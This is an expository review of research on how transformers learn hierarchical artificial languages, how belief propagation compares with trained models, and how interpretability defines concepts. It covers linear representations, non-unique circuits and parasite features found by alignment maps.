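In the original Random Hierarchy Model, every sentence has the same tree shape, so a token's position determines which other tokens it is grouped with. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxed this by mixing rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three. A four-level language then has sentences of 16 to 81 tokens, and a learner has to find where each unit begins and ends.

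This also makes short strings ambiguous. In "The complex houses soldiers", the first three words look like a noun phrase until one reads the fourth. Parley and colleagues showed that correlations over longer stretches can resolve such ambiguities. The number of examples needed still grew only as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agreed. But these networks learned from labels, so we do not know whether the same scaling holds for predicting the next token. All tokens were also still at the same depth, and no symbol could contain another of its own kind, whereas in natural language a clause can contain another clause.

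Random rules are harder to replace because they make it very likely that different symbols have different surroundings, which the learning mechanism needs. The rules of human languages did not arise at random. The correlations in TinyStories and WikiText show that real text contains a signal, but they don't show that the signal is clear enough to separate all the categories a speaker uses.

A more basic limit is that a hidden symbol can hold little information. In our example, a stretch of eight tokens becomes one of 16 symbols, and it affects the rest of the sentence only through that symbol. This is a reasonable model of a grammatical category such as "noun phrase", but a poor model of "The dog bites the man", because later sentences may depend on who bit whom. McCoy and colleagues could recover simple sentences word for word from the vector at the full stop, so language models evidently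 keep much more than a category. The theory explains how a network learns to ignore differences between strings, but binding requires the network to preserve some of those differences.

The symbols in these artificial languages also don't refer to anything, and two strings belong together only because they are interchangeable in every context. Sentences in natural language can share a theme without being interchangeable. "The mill closed in March" may lead to a sentence about lost wages, and "The last grocer left in June" to one about where to buy bread, but given how towns work, both suggest that the town is declining. To cover such themes, the theory would need to allow groups whose members share only some contexts, and strings that belong to several groups at once.

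## Comparing trained transformers with the optimal predictor

The theory of the Random Hierarchy Model predicts how many examples a network needs to learn each level of an artificial language, but not what the network's layers contain after training. To predict the layers' contents, researchers start with the optimal way to predict the next token when the language's rules are known. They assign the steps of this calculation to successive layers and compare the result with trained transformers. The predictions agree well with transformers trained on artificial languages, and one new prediction has also held in real language models. But most of the evidence shows only that the layers contain the expected information, not that the models use it.

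### Belief propagation on four tokens

"x y x z" is a sentence in the toy language from the previous section. The language's hidden symbols are A ("x y" or "z z"), B ("y x" or "x z") and C ("y y" or "z x"). A is followed by B or C with equal probability.

Belief propagation gives the exact probability of each possible next token. It works up the tree to calculate how well each hidden symbol fits the tokens below it, then back down to calculate which symbols can come next.

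| Step | After "x y" | After "x y x" |
|---|---|---|
| Up: symbol above the current token | A | A or B, 50% each |
| Down: symbol above the next token, judged from outside its own pair | B or C, 50% each | B or C, 50% each |
| Down: next token | x 25%, y 50%, z 25% | z 100% |

The third token by itself could begin either "x y" or "x z". But it comes after A, and of the two symbols that can follow A, only B has a rule that begins with "x", so the fourth token must be "z".

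For rules that produce pairs, the two kinds of step are

$$u_b = \sum_{b\to a_1a_2} u_{a_1}u_{a_2}, \qquad d_a = \sum_{b\to a'a} d_b\,u_{a'}$$

Here *u* is a message passed up and *d* a message passed down, and each sum runs over the legal rules. The second formula applies to the second symbol in a pair, after *a*′. A token the model has read has a *u* of 1, and tokens still to come are all equally likely. After each step, the algorithm rescales the numbers to add up to 1.

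### One step in each layer

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a theoretical network that performs one step in each layer. A language with *L* levels of rules takes *L* − 1 steps up and *L* steps down, so the network has 2*L* − 1 layers. The toy language needs three layers, and a language with four levels needs seven.

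Each layer also keeps the earlier upward messages, because the downward steps need them. A transformer's residual stream can retain messages after their last use, so the theoretical network gradually weakens these messages instead of deleting them. Doshi and colleagues halve the messages' strength at each layer, partly because this setting matches trained transformers well. Other settings gave the same overall pattern.

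The transformer that Nandakumar and colleagues designed by hand also works up the tree and then back down. A trained model that predicts these languages perfectly must output the same probabilities as belief propagation, but it could compute them differently.

### Early evidence of parsing

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied the inside-outside algorithm, which extends belief propagation to sentences whose tree is unknown. They designed a transformer that runs the algorithm in 2*L* − 1 layers, where *L* is the number of words in the sentence, not the depth of the tree. For a 25-word sentence and a standard English grammar, the design needs 49 layers with about 1,600 heads each, whereas BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer and loses less than 10 per cent of its parsing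 accuracy.

They also trained models on text generated from the English grammar, which has realistic syntax but no meaning that a probe could exploit. A small neural network, used as a probe, could estimate the algorithm's probabilities from the models' vectors. In the main model, its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. A linear probe reached only 0.51 on the ten-word spans, so the neural probe may have computed part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the vectors.

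Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on artificial grammars with strings of up to 729 tokens. On the hardest of their main grammars, linear probes on a model with rotary position encoding identified the hidden symbols above each token with at least 93 per cent accuracy at every level they tested. On an untrained network, accuracy was 45 to 71 per cent. The information about a symbol was concentrated around the last token of its span, as we would expect from the causal mask. Attention also tended to go from the end of one span to the end of the neighbouring one, which is where a parser would find the parts it has to combine.

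Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, compared models with belief propagation. They trained transformers on tree-shaped data from which they had removed the correlations above a chosen level. On data with the full structure, these models were exactly as accurate as a version of belief propagation that wrongly assumed the reduced structure. Sharing the algorithm's errors is better evidence that the models work like belief propagation than sharing its correct answers, which any good predictor would get right.

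### Two languages with the same upper rules

Doshi and colleagues used belief propagation to explain why multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly. They generated pairs of artificial languages with four levels of rules. The languages in each pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have their own symbols and rules at the lower levels. To create a translation pair, they generated the upper part of a tree once and then completed it in each language.

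They trained eight-layer transformers on both languages and averaged each sentence's vectors over its tokens. To measure similarity, they used the information imbalance:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n,\,j_A(n)\big)$$

For each sentence *n*, *j*<sub>A</sub>(*n*) is the sentence whose vector is closest to that of *n* in language A, and *r*<sub>B</sub> is that sentence's rank among the neighbours of *n* in language B. The measure is near 0 if the two languages have the same neighbours and about 1 if their neighbours are unrelated. With the 2,048 pairs in this experiment, an average rank of 100 gives about 0.1. The researchers averaged the results for both directions.

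Similarity was low in the first layers, highest in the middle and low again near the output. The theoretical network has the same pattern because its early layers contain symbols of one language, its middle layers add the shared symbols, and its last layers return to one language to predict a token. Similarity is never perfect, because the middle layers still contain the lower-level symbols that the downward pass needs.

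The theory also explains three other results. Languages that share more levels have more similar representations in the middle layers. With little training data, the representations are hardly similar, because the model has not yet learned rules as high up as the shared ones. Two models that are each trained on only one of the languages also develop similar middle layers, because the same upper rules shape both.

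OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, has the same kind of profile for English sentences and their Polish translations. This agreement is only weak evidence for belief propagation in particular, because any model that turns words into a meaning and then back into words would have representations that are most similar across languages in the middle layers.

The theory also predicts quantities less exactly. Similarity falls when one language makes up a smaller share of the training data, as with natural languages that have little text online. The imbalance follows an approximate power law in both cases, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the artificial languages and 0.2 for the natural ones. This comparison is rough because a language's online presence is only a stand-in for its share of the training data.

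### Similarity without alignment

A model could represent a shared symbol in the first of two numbers for language A and in the second for language B. The distances between sentences would then be the same in both languages, so the similarity would be perfect. But a linear probe trained on language A would rely on the first number and fail on language B. Doshi and colleagues reserve the term alignment for cases where the model uses the same directions for both languages, so that the probe works on both.

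They found that shared rules produce similarity, but alignment also requires sentences that mix the two languages. In most experiments, they replaced each lower part of a tree with its version in the other language 10 per cent of the time. Without mixing, probes trained on one language transferred poorly to the other, however much data the model had seen.

With mixing, the amount of training data needed for alignment was inversely proportional to the mixing rate ε:

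$$P_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the rate doubles the number of sentences needed, because a model can connect the symbols of the two languages only when they occur together, and the number of such cases is proportional to ε*P*.

A similarity score cannot establish that a model has a single concept for a word across all languages, because two separate sets of directions can have the same geometry.

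### Subtracting what the previous layer predicts

In the theoretical network, each layer on the way up adds one new message to those it has kept. The older messages are more specific to one language, so removing them should make translations look more alike. Doshi and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from each layer to the next and subtracted its prediction:

$$r^{(k)} = h^{(k)} - \big(h^{(k-1)}W_k + b_k\big)$$

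The remainder *r* is called the layerwise novelty. The map can predict any message that the model merely carries forward, but it cannot fully predict a new upward message, because a new upward message depends on products of earlier messages.

In the first half of the network, including at the peak, the novelty was more similar across the artificial languages than the full vectors were. In the later layers it was less similar, again as predicted, because the messages carried forward by then include the shared symbols, which the subtraction removes.

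The researchers then tested the method on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using European Parliament sentences in English, Romanian and Polish. In most layers, the novelty was more similar across languages than the full vectors were. The result generally held in the middle layers for a third model, EuroLLM-9B, and for German and Finnish. Subtracting the previous layer's vector without fitting a map gave less consistent improvements.

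This is the best evidence that the theory applies at least partly to real language models, since the theory predicted the effect of an operation that nobody had tried on them for this purpose. But the prediction relies only on the theory's claim that layers compute increasingly shared content while the residual stream still carries surface details, and a model could fit that description without doing belief propagation.

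### A shortcut past the downward pass

A model can also combine the steps down the tree into one. After "x y x" in the toy language, it could go directly from "the first pair is A" and "the third token is x" to "z", without first representing that the next hidden symbol is B or C. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, designed a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the sentence length. They found that trained models closely resembled it in their predictions and internal representations. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary for predicting the next token.

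In this solution, as Doshi and colleagues describe it, the upward pass stays the same, but the final layer combines all the messages from that pass in a single step. The whole computation takes *L* + 1 steps, or five instead of seven for a language with four levels. This works because every sentence has the same tree shape, so a token's position determines which earlier messages the model needs.

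Translations should be most similar in the middle layers if a transformer uses the full downward pass, and just before the last layer if it uses the shortcut. By this measure, transformers used the shortcut when the training data contained no mixed sentences. They switched to the full pass as the mixing rate and the amount of data grew, at about the point where the languages became aligned. Doshi and colleagues suggest that mixed sentences favour the full pass because the model has to determine which language's rules apply to each part of the tree.

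They expect natural language to favour the full pass too, because its trees vary in shape. When they trained transformers on artificial languages with varying trees, similarity did peak in the middle. However, they inferred the method only from the position of this peak, so the switch needs more direct evidence.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues used four-layer models and trees with four levels. The models had too few layers to go up and down the tree one level at a time, yet their predictions were nearly optimal. The researchers showed that a transformer can do the upward and downward passes in parallel if its vectors have enough room for extra intermediate results, but they do not claim that the trained models work exactly this way. Optimal predictions are therefore compatible with at least three ways of using the layers.

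### How long activations persist

A more direct test is to look for particular hidden symbols at particular positions. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on a language with five levels and 32 tokens per sentence. They approximated each internal vector as a sum of contributions from the 63 symbols in the tree, including the tokens. If each layer resolves one more level, a symbol should appear at the last token of its span, in the layer that matches its level.

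| Layer | Position | Tokens under the predicted symbol | Share of the vector's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 99% |
| 2 | 4 | 1–4 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 1–8 | 83% |
| 4 | 16 | 1–16 | 8% |

The first three layers fit the prediction well, but the fourth does not. In the fourth layer, a sum of contributions from single symbols also could not account for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance at most positions.

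Some vectors contained predictions of symbols still to come, as the downward pass requires. In layer 4, the symbol above the next four tokens accounted for 22 per cent of the variance at position 28. In layer 5, the symbol above the next two tokens accounted for 51 per cent at position 30. A full pass up and down would take nine steps, but the model was almost optimal with only five layers, so it must have combined some steps.

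Symbols also stayed in the vectors after their spans had ended. In layer 3, the symbol above tokens 17 to 24 accounted for 90 per cent of the variance at position 24 and 79 per cent at position 25, then faded to 3 per cent by position 31. Higher symbols remain relevant for longer, so vectors in deeper layers should resemble each other over longer distances. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this with the autocorrelation

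$$c_\ell(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big]$$

which is the average dot product of two vectors τ positions apart in layer ℓ, after centring and rescaling. In layer 4, it fell in steps at the distances where the spans of the persisting symbols ended. During training, the steps appeared one at a time, each as the model learned the corresponding level. All these results come from a single grammar and a single training run, so the exact percentages may not be typical.

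For natural text, they used features from sparse autoencoders in five models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active for. The median count generally rose with depth, though it levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Shuffling the token positions removed most of this increase, so more frequent activation alone does not explain why features persist longer in deeper layers.

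We would expect a feature for a theme, such as a town's decline, to stay active for a whole paragraph. But features for a text's language or format would too, and the measurement does not distinguish the two kinds.

### Do models use the messages?

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the messages themselves, using linear regression to predict the contents of each theoretical layer from each layer of a trained transformer. The errors were small for the messages that each layer should contain. This is better evidence than a match between similarity curves, which many processes could produce, but it shows only that the information is present.

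Sometimes a successful linear probe does not show that training put the information in the vectors. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's language, only 256 two-token beginnings are possible, while the vectors have 768 dimensions. They point out that a linear probe could therefore read any property of the beginning from an untrained layer. They partly avoid this problem by fitting all the symbols together, which attributes to each symbol only what the others do not explain.

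Researchers could test whether a model uses the messages by changing them. After "x y", the upward message is A. If they replaced it with B in the layer where it should be according to the theory, the probabilities of x, y and z as the third token should change from 25, 50 and 25 per cent to 50, 25 and 25. Replacing the vector with one from "z z" should leave the probabilities unchanged, since "z z" also comes from A. To distinguish the full pass from the shortcut, they could change the message "B or C" to "B". This should make z impossible as the third token if the model uses the full pass, but a model that uses the shortcut would have no such message to change.

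None of these papers reports such an experiment. Cagnetta and Acevedo did remove persistent features from language models. Removing a single one lowered the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 per cent, compared with at most 0.7 per cent for a feature that did not persist. But they did not measure the effect on the models' predictions, and removing a shared component from vectors makes them less similar almost by definition.

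Sharma, Dawes and Raval come closer in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They combined probes with interventions on transformers trained to process nested brackets, to distinguish the structure a probe can read from the structure the model uses. They studied residual stream geometry and attention patterns that work like a stack, rather than probabilities of hidden symbols.

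Nobody knows the exact rules of natural language, so researchers have no exact messages to replace. They can still test the broader idea that models separate meaning from the language that expresses it. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dumas and colleagues that used activation patching to find language-independent representations of concepts. This is causal evidence for shared concepts, but it does not show whether a model forms them by anything like belief propagation.

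## Defining a concept inside a network

A theory of how models compose concepts needs a definition of a concept inside a network, and researchers have not agreed on one. Depending on the experiment, a concept may be a hidden symbol of a grammar, a feature of a sparse autoencoder or a vector that the Jacobian lens reads. Most researchers assume that concepts are directions in activation space, and recent theories explain how training could produce them in simplified networks. But a direction can pass the usual causal tests without playing any part in the model's normal computation, and many incompatible explanations can fit the same network perfectly.

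### Reading, changing and using a direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a formal version for concepts with two values, such as male and female. Changing only the concept must always move the vector in the same direction *d*, though not always by the same distance:

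$$h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{queen}} = \lambda_1 d, \qquad h_{\text{man}} - h_{\text{woman}} = \lambda_2 d, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 > 0$$

In practice, people often use a weaker definition. They may mean that a linear probe can read the concept, so that for some direction *w* the product *w* · *h* is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Or they may mean that adding a vector to *h* changes the output in the expected way, called steering. Neither result shows that the model's later layers depend on the direction when nobody intervenes.

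*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose someone adds a neuron to a model of English that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, yet the model behaves as before. Conversely, a direction can change the output without recording anything about the input. For example, it might add the same amount to the result of every sum.

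*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes a stricter standard from philosophy. Part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the part can get the property wrong. The "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to this standard, since the model used them to name the capital. When researchers swapped in "California" features, the model's internal state misrepresented where Dallas is.

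### Circles and onions

A representation that meets this standard need not be a single direction. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A linear probe can pick out each day, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction. But adding the same vector to every day cannot move each one to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is at an angle of 154 degrees to the step from Thursday to Friday. The model would have to rotate each day's vector instead. Joshua Engels and colleagues found circular features of this kind in language models.

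Whether circular features refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Geiger and colleagues count them as multidimensional linear features because a circle lies in a plane. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work on circular features as evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

Small recurrent networks provide a clearer counterexample. In a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, such networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's size. Suppose the symbol A adds 1 along its direction when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The sequence A A then gives 1.1 along that same direction, so no direction represents the second position alone. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation.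 As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by testing whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A concept can therefore look non-linear because the researchers' categories differ from the network's.

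### How training can line up directions

Yang and colleagues asked when training makes a concept's directions agree. In their setting, a network processes objects that vary in shape and colour. They measured the direction from circles to squares separately for red objects and blue ones, and defined the concept's abstraction score as the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

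A score of 1 means that the formal hypothesis holds for shape. To see what lowers the score, let *s* be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let *c* be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average vector for each kind of object then has the form

$$h = m + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,e$$

The vector *e* is an interaction, which depends on the combination of shape and colour. The shape direction is 2(*a* + *e*) for red objects and 2(*a* − *e*) for blue ones. If *a* and *e* are at right angles, this gives

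$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

If *a* is twice as long as *e*, for example, ν is ¼ and the score is 0.6.

To solve the equations of training exactly, Yang and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. They also assumed that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Let ν<sub>x</sub> measure the interaction in the inputs and ν<sub>y</sub> the interaction in the outputs that the network has to learn. The hidden layer's score then ends at

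$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

In one simulation, ν<sub>x</sub> was 0.39 and ν<sub>y</sub> was 0.08, which correspond to scores of 0.44 for the inputs and 0.85 for the outputs. The formula gives the hidden layer a final score between them, 0.70. The hidden layer's score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the outputs contain no interaction.

Adding layers brings the last hidden layer closer to the outputs. With ten hidden layers instead of one, the same data would give a score of 0.83. The score can also rise above its final value during training, especially when the initial weights are small, so a concept may look more linear partway through training than at the end. Small image networks with nonlinear functions showed similar effects of depth and initial weights.

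For a concept such as English to Spanish, each pair of words, like "man" and "hombre", gives one difference vector. The concept's abstraction score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common types of nonlinear function cannot raise a positive score and generally lower it. They tested this prediction on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts with 80 word pairs each.

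The score averaged 0.207 at the last layer. When the researchers made the last MLP linear, the score rose for all 18 concepts, to an average of 0.242. The average accuracy of linear probes in telling the two languages apart in new word pairs also rose, from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent.

The original cosine of 0.207 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees between difference vectors, which is far from the parallel directions of the formal hypothesis. Yet the probes were right over 94 per cent of the time. This is possible because the difference vectors can share one component and vary in everything else. If they all have the same length, their cosine similarity to the average difference is about 0.47, which can be enough for a probe. A probe can therefore detect a concept with high accuracy even if the concept is not a direction in the strict sense.

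The experiment tests the proof about nonlinear functions but not the account of training, and it uses isolated words. The theory also covers only two concepts at a time and treats their interaction as noise. But the interaction is often what matters in composition, as in idioms such as "kicked the bucket".

### Associations from the first steps of training

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, start from real text instead of two chosen concepts, and take their examples from TinyStories. They study transformers without MLPs at the beginning of training, when the weights are so small that one term of the gradient outweighs the others. This term depends on three statistics of the text.

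| Statistic | What it measures | Words it relates |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | How often one word directly follows another | "red" and "truck" |
| Interchangeability | How similar the words that come before two words are | "happy" and "sad" |
| Context | How often one word appears anywhere before another | "fish" and "pond" |

Each weight matrix is approximately a product of these statistics. After *s* steps with learning rate η, the output matrix and the value matrix, which determines what attention copies, are

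$$W_{\text{out}} \approx s\,\eta\,B, \qquad V \approx \frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top$$

where *B* contains the bigram statistics and Φ the context statistics. The output matrix can learn directly which words follow which. The value matrix affects predictions only through the output matrix, which starts near zero, so at first it grows more slowly. The weights that decide where to attend depend on both and lag further behind, growing roughly with the fourth power of the number of steps. They combine all three statistics, so that a word attends to earlier words that help predict what follows it.

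The proof guarantees this approximation for only about five steps under the main experiment's settings, but in practice it lasted much longer. When Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 at the end. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, equivalent to narrowing the next word from 3,000 equally likely candidates to about 210. The theory therefore still held after substantial learning, although the model was far from fluent.

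They also tested Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with MLPs, by giving it one token at a time. Early in training, the relations between tokens in its layers closely matched the predictions. The relations then drifted away from the predictions, starting in the lower layers.

This derivation explains why a model learns to associate "fish" with "pond" before it can write a coherent sentence. Interchangeability resembles the signal that reveals synonyms in the Random Hierarchy Model, but it applies to single tokens instead of strings. Each of the three statistics relates one token to one other token, and none records what two tokens mean together. The context statistic also ignores word order, so, like a plain sum of word vectors, it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

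### Many explanations for one small network

Causal tests might identify the right concepts even without an agreed definition of a concept. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods need different intermediate results, so they are different explanations of how the network works.

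The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every input even without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit allowed 536 ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons, all consistent with the neurons' activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for their intermediate results. Both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, with 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

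Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which may mean that the extra functions leave less room for alternative interpretations. This effect levelled off after about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues give a simple example of the problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Suppose neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because both contain one neuron. But switching on A while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only B cannot explain. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, so the right circuit contains both. In a large network,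 nobody knows which set of interventions would be enough to identify the right circuit.

Language models contain such duplicates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews cases in which backup heads compensate when researchers disable an important head, and others in which parallel pathways in Llama-2-7b write the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative sufficient subsets were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

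Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. This comparison only works if the rival explanations of a network also agree in their predictions. The competing circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, so further experiments could in principle distinguish between them.

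### When the map does the work

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a map to find it. The usual method, distributed alignment search, starts from a proposed algorithm with an intermediate result. It learns a rotation of a layer's vectors so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs of the network has the same effect on the output as swapping the intermediate result between two runs of the algorithm. If the swaps succeed, researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

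In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues let the map be any reversible function. They proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same vector in any layer, and that every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from its vector, computing the algorithm's answer and choosing a vector that makes the network output that answer.

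This also happened in practice. In one task, a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. With a non-linear map, the swaps worked 100 per cent of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Testing on new data offers some protection, since most of the swaps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Linear maps also improved roughly as the model itself did during training, which fits the idea that they detect something real. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

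Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They think the choice of maps should depend on what we want explanations to achieve, and they connect this to predicting how a system generalizes.

Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, as Sutter and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features*. Suppose the first number in a vector records gender (−1 for male and 1 for female), and no later layer reads it. The second number controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so their vectors are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A linear map can measure the difference in the first number and apply it along (1, 1). Transferring the gender of "woman" to "man" then gives

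$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model chose the verb's number by gender, although it never does. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found a map with this effect in the language model Pythia-1b.

Their other main example is more worrying, because the feature sounds plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a linear map to find two dimensions where swapping the "carry" lowered the answer from 91 to 81. But removing these dimensions only reduced accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models can compensate for missing parts, so this does not prove that the dimensions were unused. More tellingly, similar maps could use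 the same information about the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

In both examples, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output, whereas the two directions were aligned for real agreement between subject and verb. Researchers could check for parasite features by measuring this angle, though Sutter and colleagues don't claim the check catches every case.

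Experiments that copy a whole vector between runs, like the ones on split words, avoid parasite features because they involve no learned map, but they show only that the information is somewhere in the vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about causal tests in general, which is that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

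### Deriving concepts from training and data

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace part of the difficulty to the first step, dividing a network into parts. Neurons, heads and layers are parts of the design, but the computation need not divide in the same way. Methods that look for other parts, such as sparse autoencoders, lack solid theoretical foundations. The 2026 evidence for readable neurons weakens the case against neurons as units but does not supply those foundations. Sharkey and colleagues also set a practical standard for understanding a mechanism: it should make it possible to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

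In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose to build the foundations by studying training, a programme they call learning mechanics. They want to derive a network's hidden representations, weights and performance from its architecture, data, task and weight-update rule. If this succeeded, theorists could work out from the data which distinctions a network has to represent and what form they will take, so a concept would no longer have to be defined as whatever a researcher's method finds.

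Simon and colleagues answer the worry that neural networks are black boxes by pointing out that researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight, activation and gradient. The obstacle to understanding is complexity, but they argue that regularities lie beneath it. Their evidence includes models that theorists can solve exactly, like the one Yang and colleagues later analyzed, and simple laws for quantities such as a model's loss.

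Data may be the hardest part. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that although researchers can inspect every training example, data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Existing theories avoid this problem in different ways. Yang and colleagues summarize the data in a few numbers, but someone must first choose the two concepts. Im and colleagues use real text but count only pairs of tokens. The Random Hierarchy Model contains larger units, but its rules are random. A theory of composed meaning would need a description of natural text that includes people, events and their relations, and explains how these give rise to words.

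Learning mechanics may not explain individual concepts even if it succeeds. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict aggregate statistics, and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. Theorists might predict how fast a model's loss falls without knowing how the model records who bit whom. Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to study such details, and they liken it to biology and their own work to physics. But interpretability researchers need to know what counts as a concept before they can begin, so for now they have to propose their own definitions and test them on inputs they didn't use to find the concept.
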